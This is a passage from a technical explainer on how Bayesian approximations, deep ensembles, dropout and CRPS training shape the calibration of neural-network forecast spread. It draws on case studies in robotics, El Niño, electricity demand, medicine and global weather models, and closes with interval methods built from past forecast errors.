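as Fan, Gagne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation*. The first term rewards weights that fit the data. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to the prior, and π = 1 gives it the standard Bayesian weight. To forecast, the program draws perhaps 100 sets of weights from q. Treating the weights as independent distorts the spread. If two weights have equal variances and a posterior correlation of 0.9, the best independent Gaussians have standard deviations only 0.44 times the true ones. A forecast that depends on the sum of the two weights then has about a third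 of the right parameter spread, while one that depends on their difference has about 1.4 times too much.

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. Training ends at the weights ŵ where the negative log posterior L is lowest, and near that point L is roughly a parabola. For a single weight,

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½H(w − ŵ)²

where H is the curvature, so the posterior is approximately Gaussian with mean ŵ and variance 1/H. For the shop that forecasts with its average sales, H is n/σ² and the variance is σ²/n, which is exact. For a network with a million weights, H is a matrix with a trillion entries, so practical versions keep only part of it. The method also covers only the one peak that training happened to find.

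Dropout switches off random units at each training step to reduce overfitting. Most users turn it off when they forecast. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times and treats the variation in the outputs as parameter uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that this is a form of variational inference. But the variation depends heavily on the dropout rate. In a network with one unit and a rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the outputs is one third of the forecast, whether the network was trained on ten observations or ten million. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, so a dropout rate chosen without the data is hard to interpret as Bayesian.

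A deep ensemble trains several networks, typically five, on the same data from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried giving each network its own resampled dataset, but the forecasts got worse, perhaps because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct observations. Each network m outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². The forecast is an equal mixture of the M Gaussians, and its variance is

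(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. This is the average member variance plus the variance of the member means, so it is the law of total variance with the networks standing in for the plausible parameter values. For example, five networks with means of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 and standard deviations of 4 have a combined variance of 16 + 2 = 18, a spread of 4.2. Their disagreement alone would give a spread of 1.4.

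A prior-fitted network is trained on simulated data before any real data arrive. Its developers write a simulator that draws a random process from a prior and generates a dataset from it. The network receives the dataset with one outcome hidden and outputs a distribution for that outcome, and training minimises the log score over many simulated datasets. By Aitchison's result, the best possible output is the posterior predictive distribution. The trained network can forecast from real data without further fitting, but it approximates that distribution well only for real processes that resemble the simulated ones.

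### Is a deep ensemble Bayesian?

Researchers disagree about whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian. The argument in favour is that network training often includes a penalty on large weights, which makes the training loss equal to the negative log posterior under a Gaussian prior. Each network therefore ends near a peak of the posterior, and the ensemble averages over several peaks. McAfee and Barnes say this is why ensembles often beat variational inference, which usually describes only one peak.

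The argument against treating ensembles as Bayesian is that adding networks does not bring the ensemble closer to the true posterior. Each network represents only a peak of the posterior, not the region around it, and all networks get equal weight, regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds each one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented the method as non-Bayesian, arguing that Bayesian averaging gradually selects the single best model, whereas an ensemble combines models and may do better when none of them is right.

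Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) replied in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* by showing that a deep ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging under a prior that is learned from the data and puts all its probability on a few points. The derivation is valid, but such a prior gives little reassurance about the spread. If five copies of the shop's model each learn the average sales, they all arrive at the same x̄. The prior then has one point, the copies agree exactly, and the forecast omits the variance σ²/n for uncertainty about the average. An ensemble for the random walk with drift would likewise reproduce the plug-in forecast.

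How much the networks disagree matters more for calibration than whether the method is called Bayesian. Suppose each network's mean differs from the true mean by an error that all the networks share, with variance c, plus an individual error with variance d². In a large ensemble the individual errors average out, so the variance of the forecast error is σ² + c, where σ² is the noise variance. If the networks have learned the noise correctly, the stated variance is σ² + d², which is right only if d² = c. For exact draws from the posterior, the two are equal on average when the model and prior are right, because the truth behaves like one more draw. Training networks from different random starting weights does not guarantee this equality.

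### A robot simulator that ranks its errors correctly

Spread can rank forecasts by reliability and indicate how large their errors will be. An ensemble's spread can rank forecasts well but still be a very poor estimate of error size.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) found this in a network that simulates a four-legged robot. The network predicts 45 measurements of the robot's body 50 times a second, and engineers train walking controllers inside it over rollouts of 100 steps. The version Singh tested has five output heads, and training subtracts the disagreement between them from the controller's reward. This should keep the controller away from situations that the simulator predicts poorly.

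Singh compared the disagreement with the actual errors on 20 separate stretches of recorded walking. At 100 steps, the two had a rank correlation of 0.90. Rank correlation depends only on order, so multiplying every spread by ten would not change it. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the forecast, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian forecast. To reach 68%, the spread would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step, 31 times larger at 100 steps and 42 times larger at 368.

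The rank correlation is high partly because errors grow along a rollout, as does almost any quantity that accumulates. But the disagreement ranked errors better than the step number at every horizon of eight steps or more. Singh's second paper, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), reports the same measurements and adds that the correlation was still 0.42 after holding both the rollout and the step fixed.

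Two design choices explain much of why the spread is too small. The five heads share 89% of their parameters, which limits how much their predictions can differ. The program also feeds the average of the five predictions back in at each step, so all five heads continue from the same simulated history and their differences can't accumulate. A forecast that feeds back its mean loses spread in the same way.

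The third problem is that the training loss pushes the noise estimate toward zero. Each head outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, but the loss is the squared error of a random draw from the predicted distribution. Its expected value is (μ − y)² + σ², an improper score that is lowest when σ is zero. One step ahead, the noise estimate was 1,827 times smaller than the error. On artificial data with known noise, the estimate was 22 times too small under this loss and almost exactly right on average under the Gaussian likelihood. For the robot, switching to the likelihood stopped the estimate from collapsing but gave nearly the same value for every input.

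The table shows how much coverage improved at 100 steps when each head or network continued from its own predictions. Singh trained the separate networks on much less data than was used for the released model.

| Ensemble | What the rollout feeds back | Coverage (target 68%) | Test stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, five heads | Average of the heads | 4.6% | 20 |
| Released model, five heads | Each head's own prediction | 33% | 20 |
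| Singh's models, five heads | Each head's own prediction | 42% | 20 |
| Three separate networks | Each network's own prediction | 48% | 20 |
| Five separate networks | Each network's own prediction | 60% | 4 |

Even separate networks had too little spread, so they must share part of the error, which means c is larger than d². The released model may have trained on the recordings that Singh used for testing. For Singh's own models, testing on training data made the shortfall at 100 steps look about a third smaller, so the released model might do worse on new data.

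The robot's developers never claimed that the disagreement was a calibrated interval. Training a controller can tolerate a spread that is too small by a constant factor, because engineers can increase the penalty to compensate. But no single penalty can correct a factor that grows from 6.6 to 31 within one rollout. A separate multiplier for each horizon, fitted on nine recordings and tested on the tenth, brought one-standard-deviation coverage within ten points of the expected 68%. However, two standard deviations still covered only 84% of outcomes at 100 steps instead of 95%. The multipliers had mixed success with Singh's own models on recordings those models had never trained on.

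### El Niño in a warming climate

McAfee and Barnes tested much larger ensembles, each with 100 networks, on El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. The networks received three months of maps of sea temperature, ocean heat and wind, and predicted which of four equally common classes, from cold to warm, the Pacific would be in for each of the next 24 months. All the data came from a climate model, which let the researchers train on 20 simulated histories and test on 25 others.

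For 1850 to 1949, the ensembles were more accurate than any of their individual networks, and most of the gain came from the first 10 to 20 networks. But for forecasts up to three months ahead, they had worse log scores than the best individual network, and worse Brier scores, a proper score that averages squared errors in the forecast probabilities. The ensembles were underconfident because averaging well-calibrated forecasts makes the probabilities less extreme, even though the averaged forecast is more accurate.

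In the Gaussian case, a network that is calibrated on its own has variance σ² + c + d², which already includes both the shared error (c) and the individual error (d²). Adding the disagreement between networks raises the ensemble's stated variance to σ² + c + 2d², but its actual error variance is only σ² + c. With σ² = 1, c = 0 and d² = 0.25, the stated standard deviation is 22% too large. McAfee and Barnes found that rescaling the ensemble's probabilities corrected most of this bias.

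The researchers then tested the ensembles on simulated climates up to 2098 under a strong-warming scenario. Forecasts got worse from the early to middle part of the century, and the disagreement between networks began to rise around 2040. It rose most in the ensembles trained only on data up to 1949 or 2024, which included no such conditions. But for forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the networks' average noise estimate fell slightly, so a single network's forecasts would have become more confident as they got worse.

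This is good evidence that disagreement between networks can indicate unfamiliar inputs. It is weaker evidence that the amount of disagreement shows how much the forecasts worsen, because disagreement increased most at the shortest horizons, while the log score deteriorated relatively more at five to ten months. Disagreement also can't reveal every change. If warming altered how the ocean responds to familiar conditions, all 100 networks could make the same wrong forecast.

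### Storms and electricity demand

Fan and colleagues compared several approximations by using satellite images to predict whether a thunderstorm would form in a 48-kilometre square 10 to 60 minutes later. They trained on about 45,000 cases from the summer of 2020 in the US Great Plains and tested on about 30,000 from June 2021. Each method averaged 100 forecasts and was scored by how much it improved the Brier score over always forecasting the average storm frequency.

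An ensemble of networks with different starting weights, combined with dropout, scored best at every horizon, 8% to 20% higher than a single ordinary network, and had the best-calibrated probabilities. The variational network beat the ordinary one at 10 minutes but was worse at longer horizons. Fan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of training so many parameters, but they had also tuned the method only at 10 minutes. When they centred the prior on the weights of the ordinary trained network, variational inference trained much faster and did slightly better than the ordinary network at all horizons. This suggests that the earlier failure was due more to training than to Bayesian averaging.

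Fan and colleagues also describe the methods' uncertainty as well calibrated, partly because errors fell when they discarded the cases with the most disagreement. That test shows only that the spread ranks cases usefully, since multiplying all the spreads by a constant would not change the result. For a yes-or-no event, most users need calibrated probabilities, and the comparison of forecast probabilities with storm frequencies is better evidence of calibration. In two case studies, the ensembles with different starting weights also gave too high a chance of storms in clear areas where none formed.

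Debnath and Mia (2026) report much stronger results for a Bayesian network in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*. A transformer is a network that learns which parts of its input to weigh most heavily. Theirs adds dropout at forecast time, variational layers and random noise in the weighting. It outputs seven quantiles, which they recalibrated on 2021 data. They tested it on hourly electricity demand in five power grids in 2022 and 2023.

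| Method, eastern US grid | CRPS, 24 hours | Coverage of 90% interval, 24 hours | Coverage, one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-network ensemble | 0.0312 | 89.2% | 83.1% |
| Bayesian transformer | 0.0289 | 90.4% | 89.8% |

During heatwaves, the average coverage across the five grids was 89.6% for the Bayesian transformer and 85.1% for the ensemble.

The comparison is unfair to the ensemble. Its five transformers were trained on squared error, and Debnath and Mia take the spread of the five forecasts as the whole distribution, with no noise term or recalibration. The Bayesian transformer had quantile training and recalibration. A better baseline would be five quantile-trained transformers with the same recalibration.

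The ensemble's reported coverage of 89.2% is also hard to explain. Even if five forecasts varied exactly as much as the real outcomes, the outcome would fall between the lowest and the highest only four times in six (67%). Networks trained on squared error should vary much less than that, so coverage that high is implausible unless some undescribed step widened the intervals. Debnath and Mia also report 88.9% coverage for Winter Storm Uri as a test result. The storm hit Texas in February 2021, but their test data begin in January 2022, and February 2021 is among the months they used to fit the recalibration.

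Their comparison of partial versions is more informative about the Bayesian components. Without the final recalibration, coverage was 89.9% and the CRPS was 0.0293, so recalibration explains little of the model's advantage on ordinary days. The effect of quantile training is harder to judge, because reported coverage is also close to 90% for the versions without it, even though their intervals come from variation that should leave out most of the noise.

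### A network trained on simulated patients

In *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction*, Zare, Zare and colleagues (2026) trained a prior-fitted network on 2.56 million simulated datasets in which treatments and patients' conditions influence each other over time. Without further training, the network forecast outcomes in three medical simulations and in real intensive-care records. One step ahead, its point forecasts had the lowest average error of the seven methods tested, although the other six had trained on each problem separately.

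| One step ahead | Coverage of 80% interval | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 70.3% | 78.1% |
| HIV | 75.3% | 84.9% |
| Intensive care | 72.7% | 83.6% |
| Warfarin (a blood thinner) | 86.3% | 93.4% |

The network was overconfident in three of the four cases. Its 80% intervals contained 76% of outcomes overall, but coverage differed between cases. In the cancer simulation, the average stated standard deviation was about a third of the root-mean-square error, yet the 80% intervals still contained 70% of outcomes. Gaussian errors of that size would have put only about 32% inside, so a few very large errors probably account for much of the gap between the stated standard deviation and the root-mean-square error.

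These results are for one-step forecasts, the easiest case. For forecasts up to five steps ahead, the program feeds back the mean at each step, so the longer intervals are probably even less reliable. Zare and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs to carry uncertainty forward better, and suggest sampling the intermediate outcomes instead.

### Changed inputs and cold posteriors

Bayesian averaging doesn't always help when inputs differ from the training data. Suppose a sensor read zero throughout training. Its weight never affected the fit, so the posterior for that weight is still the prior, say N(0, 1). Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would set the weight to zero, so the forecast would ignore the sensor if it later read 2. With Bayesian averaging, each posterior draw would multiply 2 by a different random weight, which adds a standard deviation of 2 at that point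 in the network. In a linear model this only widens the forecast, which is reasonable because the sensor's effect is unknown. In a deep network the random signal also passes through every later layer and can make the forecast itself less accurate.

*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), which compares nine approximations on sleep recordings, says it is unsettled whether averaging helps when inputs change. It cites a large 2019 comparison in which deep ensembles did well as inputs drifted further from the training data, and a 2021 study in which a more accurate posterior was not necessarily more robust. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) takes a Bayesian approach in which the prior depends on the new input, so the parameters can become more uncertain when that input differs from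 the training data. This addresses the right problem, but the forecaster then has to decide how fast the uncertainty should grow, with little data to guide the choice.

Bayesian neural networks often predict better with a posterior that is narrower than the correct one. This "cold posterior" is the correct posterior raised to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1. For a Gaussian posterior this multiplies the variance by T, so T = 0.1 reduces the standard deviation of each weight to about a third. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) traces the finding to work by Wenzel and colleagues in 2020.

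In the storm study, Fan and colleagues got the best results at 10 minutes with π = 1/3, which reduces the prior's influence. Dividing the training objective by π shows that this is the same as counting every observation three times, which also makes the posterior too narrow.

If the model and the prior were right, Aitchison's result would rule out a systematic gain from cooling, apart from errors in the approximation. A standard Gaussian prior on every weight is mainly a convenience, so it is an obvious possible cause of any gain. Gains from cooling don't show that less spread is better calibrated, because the tests often measure something else. In *Priors Matter* (2025), colder posteriors did better in simple video games, scored by the reward the program earned. A forecaster should choose the temperature by a proper score at the horizon of interest, because choosing it by point accuracy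 could easily produce a more accurate forecast whose intervals are too narrow.

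## What have learned weather models shown about ensemble spread?

Weather is probably the best test of whether neural networks produce the right spread, because forecasters can check every forecast within days. In *Sonny-ENS*, Cheon (2026) scored forecasts from 700 starting times in 2022 at every point of a global grid. A 150-year economic record, by comparison, contains only three separate 50-year periods. The atmosphere is also chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is no better than the seasonal average. The right spread therefore depends on the horizon and on the weather that day.

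Learned models can also be compared with ENS, a strong physics-based ensemble run by the European weather centre ECMWF. Its 50 forecasts start from slightly different states and include random changes to the model's physics. Most studies score forecasts against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

### Why squared-error forecasts blur

At long horizons, a single realistic forecast has a larger squared error than a smooth average. At a very long horizon, the forecast and the actual weather are unrelated draws from the climate, each with variance σ², so their expected squared difference is 2σ². The climate average has an expected squared error of σ². The root-mean-square error of a single forecast therefore levels off at √2 times that of a perfect ensemble's mean, as Leith showed in 1974.

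Cheon's figures for ECMWF's physics-based forecasts in 2020 show the gap opening. They cover geopotential at 500 hectopascals, a standard measure of the large-scale flow about five kilometres up.

| Root-mean-square error (m²/s²) | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 47 | 137 | 306 | 803 |
| Mean of ENS | 45 | 132 | 276 | 617 |
| Climate average | 819 | 820 | 821 | 822 |
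| Single forecast ÷ mean of ENS | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.30 |

A network trained on squared error can lower its score by blurring its maps, which moves it from the first row towards the second. The amount of blurring depends on the training horizon. Little is uncertain six hours ahead, so a network trained on single six-hour steps stays fairly sharp. Many developers then fine-tuned their networks on rollouts of up to three days. The best squared-error forecast at three days leaves out every feature that can't be predicted that far ahead.

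Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, measured what this did to ensembles. They used lagged ensembles, which combine forecasts of the same moment that started at different times. Each had nine members started 12 hours apart, so a "five-day" ensemble contained forecasts that were three to seven days old. Some members start after the nominal starting time, so the method can't be used for real forecasts. But it treats every model the same way and needs only an archive of single forecasts.

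GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, two leading networks at the time, had smaller single-forecast errors than ECMWF's physics-based model, and GraphCast's advantage grew at longer forecast horizons. When the three models were run as lagged ensembles, their CRPS was almost the same. GraphCast's ensemble had the least spread for a given error, and Brenowitz and colleagues suspected that its multi-step training was the cause.

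Brenowitz and colleagues fine-tuned one network, originally trained on six-hour steps, on progressively longer rollouts of up to 11 steps. Single-forecast error fell substantially, the ensemble scores improved much less, and the spread for a given error shrank with each extension. A spread-skill ratio of 1 is not a strict target for a lagged ensemble, because some members start from much more recent conditions than others and so are not interchangeable. They therefore used the lagged physics-based ensemble as their reference. The fine-tuning experiment is convincing because only the length of the rollout changed.

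### Training a network to produce spread

Developers have since changed the training loss. Several of the best current models train on the fair CRPS, a version of the CRPS that does not depend on the number of ensemble members. With two members, one training step works as follows:

1. The network receives the current weather and some random numbers, and produces a forecast x₁.
2. It receives the same weather with new random numbers, and produces x₂.
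3. At each grid point and for each variable, the program compares both forecasts with the actual value y:

   ½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ½|x₁ − x₂|

4. It averages this loss over the map and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

As in the general CRPS formula, the last term lowers the loss as the ensemble spread increases. If the network ignored the random numbers, the loss would be the absolute error.

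The whole expression is zero when y lies between the two forecasts. Otherwise it is the distance from y to the nearer one. Too much spread still raises the average loss, because both forecasts come from the same distribution, and if that distribution is too wide they often land far from y on the same side. Each training case has only one outcome, but the training data include many similar situations that turned out differently, and only a suitable spread gives a low average loss across them.

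Training a network on the ordinary CRPS of a small ensemble would give its forecasts too little spread. The score averages the distances between members but includes each member's zero distance from itself, so it rewards disagreement too little. If outcomes are Gaussian, training with two members would give a spread only 38% of the right size, and training with 16 members would give about 88%.

If one of two ensemble members is exactly right, the fair CRPS is zero wherever the other lies, so it doesn't stop the other from drifting far away. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *FourCastNet 3*, found that this occasionally made early training unstable. They began with the ordinary CRPS and 16 members, then switched to the fair version with two members and later four.

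Both versions score each grid point separately. Shuffling the ensemble members independently at each point would leave the CRPS unchanged but produce impossible weather maps. Bonev and colleagues therefore added a second CRPS term, calculated on the waves of different lengths that make up each map.

### Four networks and 32 random numbers

In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) present the functional generative network (FGN), which handles noise and parameter uncertainty with two separate mechanisms.

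The network receives 32 random numbers that alter its internal calculations in the same way across the whole globe, which is equivalent to slightly perturbing its weights. Each ensemble member gets new random numbers at every six-hour step. About 87 million output values depend on the same 32 numbers, which probably explains why neighbouring places vary together realistically even though the loss scores each place separately.

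To represent parameter uncertainty, Alet and colleagues trained a deep ensemble of four networks. Each network runs 14 of the 56 forecast members from start to finish. Switching networks at every step would let their errors partly cancel, as redrawing the drift at every step does in a simulated random walk.

FGN had a lower CRPS than GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind ensemble, in 99.9% of combinations of variable, altitude and horizon, by 6.5% on average. Its spread-skill ratio stayed close to 1 at all horizons up to 15 days. Alet and colleagues also tested a reduced version of FGN, a single network of GenCast's size trained without rollouts. Its CRPS was 2.7% lower than GenCast's on average, and adding rollout training increased the gap to 4%. The remaining 2.5 points came from the larger networks, the shorter time step and the three extra networks together, so the gain from parameter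 uncertainty alone is unclear, but it cannot be large unless the other changes made the forecasts worse.

Rollout training reduced ensemble spread when the loss was squared error. The CRPS rewards spread at each step of the rollout, so a network can learn from longer forecasts without blurring them.

### Sonny-ENS and the value of several networks

Sonny-ENS, which Cheon described in November 2026, is a much cheaper system. It takes its randomness from Monte Carlo dropout. Training has three stages:

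- 30 passes through the data from 1979 to 2018 with a root-mean-square-error loss and a single forecast
- five passes with the fair CRPS, using two forecasts that differ only in which units dropout switches off
- one pass through the 2007 to 2018 data with the fair CRPS on rollouts of one to three days

Cheon made three copies of the network for the final stage and drew 17 members from each. All training took 2.7 days on one older-generation graphics processor.

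In 2022, Sonny-ENS had a mean CRPS 8.3% lower than ENS over the first ten days, and its spread-skill ratio averaged 0.99. This ratio is better evidence of well-calibrated spread than usual, because for five upper-air variables in 2020 it stayed between 0.987 and 0.996 at every horizon. FGN, which used far more computing, had a CRPS 6.3% lower than Sonny-ENS.

The comparison with ENS somewhat favors Sonny-ENS, because Sonny-ENS started from ERA5, which also served as the truth, while ENS started from the analysis available to forecasters at the time. When Cheon started a smaller version of Sonny-ENS from an operational analysis, its CRPS rose by 9% to 14% one day ahead and by less than 1.5% at ten days. Sonny-ENS also does not vary its starting state, so its spread leaves out any error in that state. Its ratio would probably be lower in the first few days of a real forecast.

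A global average can also hide differences in forecasts of important events. For the July 2022 heatwave, when temperatures in England first exceeded 40°C, the CRPS over lead times of one to five days was 0.50 degrees for Sonny-ENS and 0.33 for ENS.

Chaos helps explain how dropout, a simple source of randomness, produces a useful spread. Cheon found that dropout disturbs the forecast mostly in the tropics, but the spread then grows mainly in the storm tracks of the middle latitudes. Over three days, the spread in 500-hectopascal geopotential grew by a factor of 4.2 near 50°N and 1.5 at the equator. The map of growth correlated at 0.91 with a standard measure of how fast storms can develop. The atmosphere amplifies even small differences, unlike an AR(1) process, where differences between sampled paths stop growing once old shocks fade.

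Cheon then removed parts of the system and measured the change in CRPS on 2019 data:

| Change | Increase in CRPS |
|---|---|
| Smaller network (21 million parameters instead of 69 million) | 5.2% |
| No rollout training | 2.8% |
| One network instead of three | 0.8% |

This suggests that the training loss and the rollouts matter much more than having several networks. If the single network and the group of three were both calibrated, a 0.8% difference would mean that errors peculiar to each network were only about 2% of the error variance. A network trained on the CRPS does not need other networks to account for its own errors, because the loss favours a spread that matches the total error on the training data, including errors from imperfect weights. Other networks help if errors are larger on new data than on the training data.

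But 0.8% is probably a low estimate of what separate training could add. Cheon's three networks have identical weights until the last stage, so they share most of their errors. FGN's four networks were trained separately from the start, but Alet and colleagues did not measure how much using four networks contributed.

### What a CRPS comparison cannot show

These experiments also don't show how using several networks affects calibration, because the CRPS rises very little when the spread is too narrow. In the Gaussian case, a spread 17% too small raises the CRPS by only 0.8%, the same increase Cheon reports for using one network. So the single network could be well calibrated with slightly larger errors, or equally accurate with 95% intervals that cover only 90% of outcomes. Cheon reports spread-skill ratios for the full system but only CRPS for the reduced versions, so the results don't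 show which is true.

Underdispersion also appears in *Otter Weather* (2026). Two versions of its network, one trained on CRPS from scratch and one fine-tuned on it, had similar scores but clearly different spread-skill ratios. The version trained from scratch was less underdispersed, and combining several networks brought the ratio even closer to 1. This is direct evidence that combining networks can improve calibration by more than the change in CRPS would indicate.

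*Vernier* (2026) describes a model of surface weather at scales below a kilometre. Across the variants tested, a lower fair CRPS tended to come with a lower spread-skill ratio, so a developer who keeps whichever change improves the CRPS could gradually make the ensemble overconfident. Reporting the spread-skill ratio and the coverage of 95% intervals for every variant would take almost no extra computation, since the forecasts already exist.

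### Too much spread on day one, too little on day three

The best systems are close to calibrated on average but still err at particular horizons.

| System | Source of spread | Spread-skill ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ENS | Varied starting states and physics | Mostly near 1, lower for some temperature and humidity variables |
| GenCast | Diffusion | Above 1 at first, near 1 from day 2 or 3 |
| FourCastNet 3 | Random inputs, trained on CRPS | Above 1 for about a day, below 1 until about day 8, then close to 1 |
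| FGN | Random inputs and four networks, trained on CRPS | Near 1 throughout |
| Sonny-ENS | Dropout and three networks, trained on CRPS | 0.99 on average |

GenCast is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a weather map over many small steps. *GenCast* (2023) attributes part of the model's excess spread on the first day or two to the scoring method. The ensemble members start from different states to represent uncertainty about the current weather, but the score treats one reconstruction of the weather as the exact truth. This makes the measured error too small at the start, so even a sensible spread looks too large.

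FourCastNet 3 starts every member from the same state, and Bonev and colleagues think this may be why its spread is low compared with that of ENS. The timing of the low spread fits this explanation, since errors in the starting state matter most in the first week. *GenCast* reports much better calibration for its own ensemble than for one made by perturbing GraphCast's starting state, which suggests that such variation alone is not enough if the network was trained to produce blurred forecasts.

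*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that estimates the current weather directly from observations instead of taking it from a weather centre. The system's ratio of spread to error was only 0.43 to 0.68 for current conditions, depending on the variable, but 0.91 to 1.10 one day later. Over days 1 to 10, it averaged 0.96 to 0.97 for five of the six main variables and 0.92 for temperature near the ground. The spread was much too small at the start but recovered within a day, which is consistent with the idea that chaotic growth can make up for a poor start.

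It is less clear whether training on CRPS gives better spread than diffusion. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two in HRRRCast, a regional model. The ten-member diffusion ensemble had too little spread for many variables and horizons, while a separate model trained on CRPS was much closer to the target. *Xaurora* (2026), another generative model, also had too little spread at short horizons. But GenCast is a diffusion model and is well calibrated, so the details of the model and its training also matter.

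### Four simulated systems with no noise

In forecasts of the real atmosphere, noise is mixed with the network's own errors. Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, removed almost all the noise by using simulations in which the current state determines the future. The network then needs spread only to account for its own imperfect knowledge. The simulations covered four systems: a swirling field that drifts and diffuses, a reacting chemical mixture, a buoyant fluid and a quantum fluid.

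Greenbury and colleagues compared networks trained on CRPS with generative networks of the same size and training time. The generative networks worked on a compressed version of each map, a common way to save computing. The researchers trained all the networks to forecast four steps at once, then ran them for 100 steps.

On average over the 100 steps, the 90% intervals of the CRPS-trained networks covered between 43% and 87% of outcomes, depending on the system. Those of the generative networks covered between 34% and 65%. For the buoyant fluid, coverage fell as follows:

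| Coverage of 90% interval, buoyant fluid | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CRPS | 73% | 37% |
| Generative, compressed maps | 60% | 19% |

Part of the shortfall comes from the size of the ensembles, not their spread. Each had ten members, and even the full range of a perfect ten-member ensemble covers only 82% of outcomes. The first-step figure for CRPS training is therefore not bad, but the drop to 37% is a real failure. Generative networks that worked on the full maps had similar coverage to the CRPS-trained networks, so compression explains much of the difference between the two methods.

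The decline with the horizon probably has two causes. These networks had no rollout training, so they never learned how large their errors become after many steps. Each ensemble also came from a single network, so its members share that network's mistakes. Greenbury and colleagues trained a second copy of each network to check that the results were stable, but reported the copies separately, so the study doesn't show whether combining them would have improved coverage.

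Greenbury and colleagues also saw coverage get worse in some training runs while the CRPS-based loss was still improving, so they chose the final version of each network by its interval score.

Finally, they trained two networks that used dropout to generate ensemble spread, one on CRPS and one on squared error with a penalty on large weights. The table gives the spread-skill ratios for the first block of forecasts.

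| System | Dropout, trained on CRPS | Dropout, trained on squared error | Error of the second network ÷ error of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swirling field | 2.16 | 1.05 | 17 |
| Buoyant fluid | 1.10 | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| Chemical mixture | 1.55 | 0.93 | 7.9 |
| Quantum fluid | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.1 |

The network trained on squared error had the better spread-skill ratio in three of the four systems, but its errors were up to 17 times larger. Dropout at a fixed rate disturbs every forecast, and here the disturbance happened to be about as large as the errors. Choosing by the ratio alone would have favored the less accurate network in those three systems.

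## Can the spread be corrected without Bayesian methods?

A forecaster can compare past forecasts with the outcomes and adjust the spread of new forecasts to match the past errors. This works with any model, including a neural network whose posterior nobody can calculate. It also accounts for errors caused by a wrong model, which that model's posterior leaves out. It mainly requires that future errors resemble past ones.

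### Intervals from past errors

The most direct method uses the errors made at each horizon:

1. Go back to a past date, fit the model to the data available then, and forecast h steps ahead.
2. Record the difference between the outcome and the forecast.
3. Move the date forward and repeat.
4. For an 80% interval, add the 10% and 90% quantiles of the recorded errors to the new forecast.

In the wandering-drift example, 50-month forecasts from 50 months of data have an error variance of 308σ². A forecaster who wrongly believed that the drift was constant could still estimate this variance from enough past errors.

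Few forecast records contain enough errors to estimate the spread separately at each horizon. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, collected 1,307 forecasts of German economic growth in the calendar years 1991 to 2022, made by ten institutions up to 104 weeks before the end of the target year. The forecasts had 525 different horizons, with only about 2.5 errors for each. They therefore pooled neighbouring horizons and assumed that uncertainty never falls as the horizon grows. In their simplest version, the errors are Gaussian and their standard deviation follows an S-shaped curve that rises with the horizon and then levels off.

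They tested each year with intervals fitted to the other years. The simplest version's 80% intervals covered 79% of outcomes for German growth, 77% for US growth and 78% for US inflation. The probabilities that US professional forecasters stated themselves were a worse guide to uncertainty than past errors. Their 80% intervals covered 86% of outcomes, and their inflation intervals were about 75% wider than the fitted ones.

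For a German forecast made in mid-September, one of the methods gives an 80% interval of ±0.34 percentage points for the current year and ±2.01 for the next. Large errors in 2020 fell outside the intervals, which Krüger and Plett find unsurprising because intervals designed to cover 80% of outcomes will not capture the errors of such a turbulent year. The levelling-off in interval width also suits growth rates better than the level of output, for which intervals should keep widening because errors in an estimated drift accumulate.

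### Training errors or real forecast errors?

Refitting a model at every past date is slow, whereas training residuals are available immediately. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (August 2026) compares the two approaches on 14,407 monthly series from the M4 contest. Each series had 27 years of data, and the forecasts ran from 1 to 12 months ahead.

The researchers took point forecasts from three standard models and built distributions around them in four ways:

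- **Signed errors:** add quantiles of the past errors to the forecast.
- **Absolute errors:** do the same with the size of the errors, which gives symmetric intervals.
- **Quantile regression:** fit a straight line that predicts each quantile from the point forecast.
- **GARCH:** fit a model in which the error variance rises after large errors.

The table shows how much each version improved the CRPS over the standard software's Gaussian intervals, averaged over the 12 horizons. The first number is for training residuals and the second is for one-step forecast errors on new data.

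| Method | Theta | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed errors | 3.1% / 2.6% | 3.3% / 1.8% | 3.5% / 3.2% |
| Absolute errors | 2.6% / 2.3% | 3.1% / 1.8% | 3.7% / 3.4% |
| Quantile regression | 4.6% / 3.5% | 0.5% / 2.3% | 4.5% / 3.9% |
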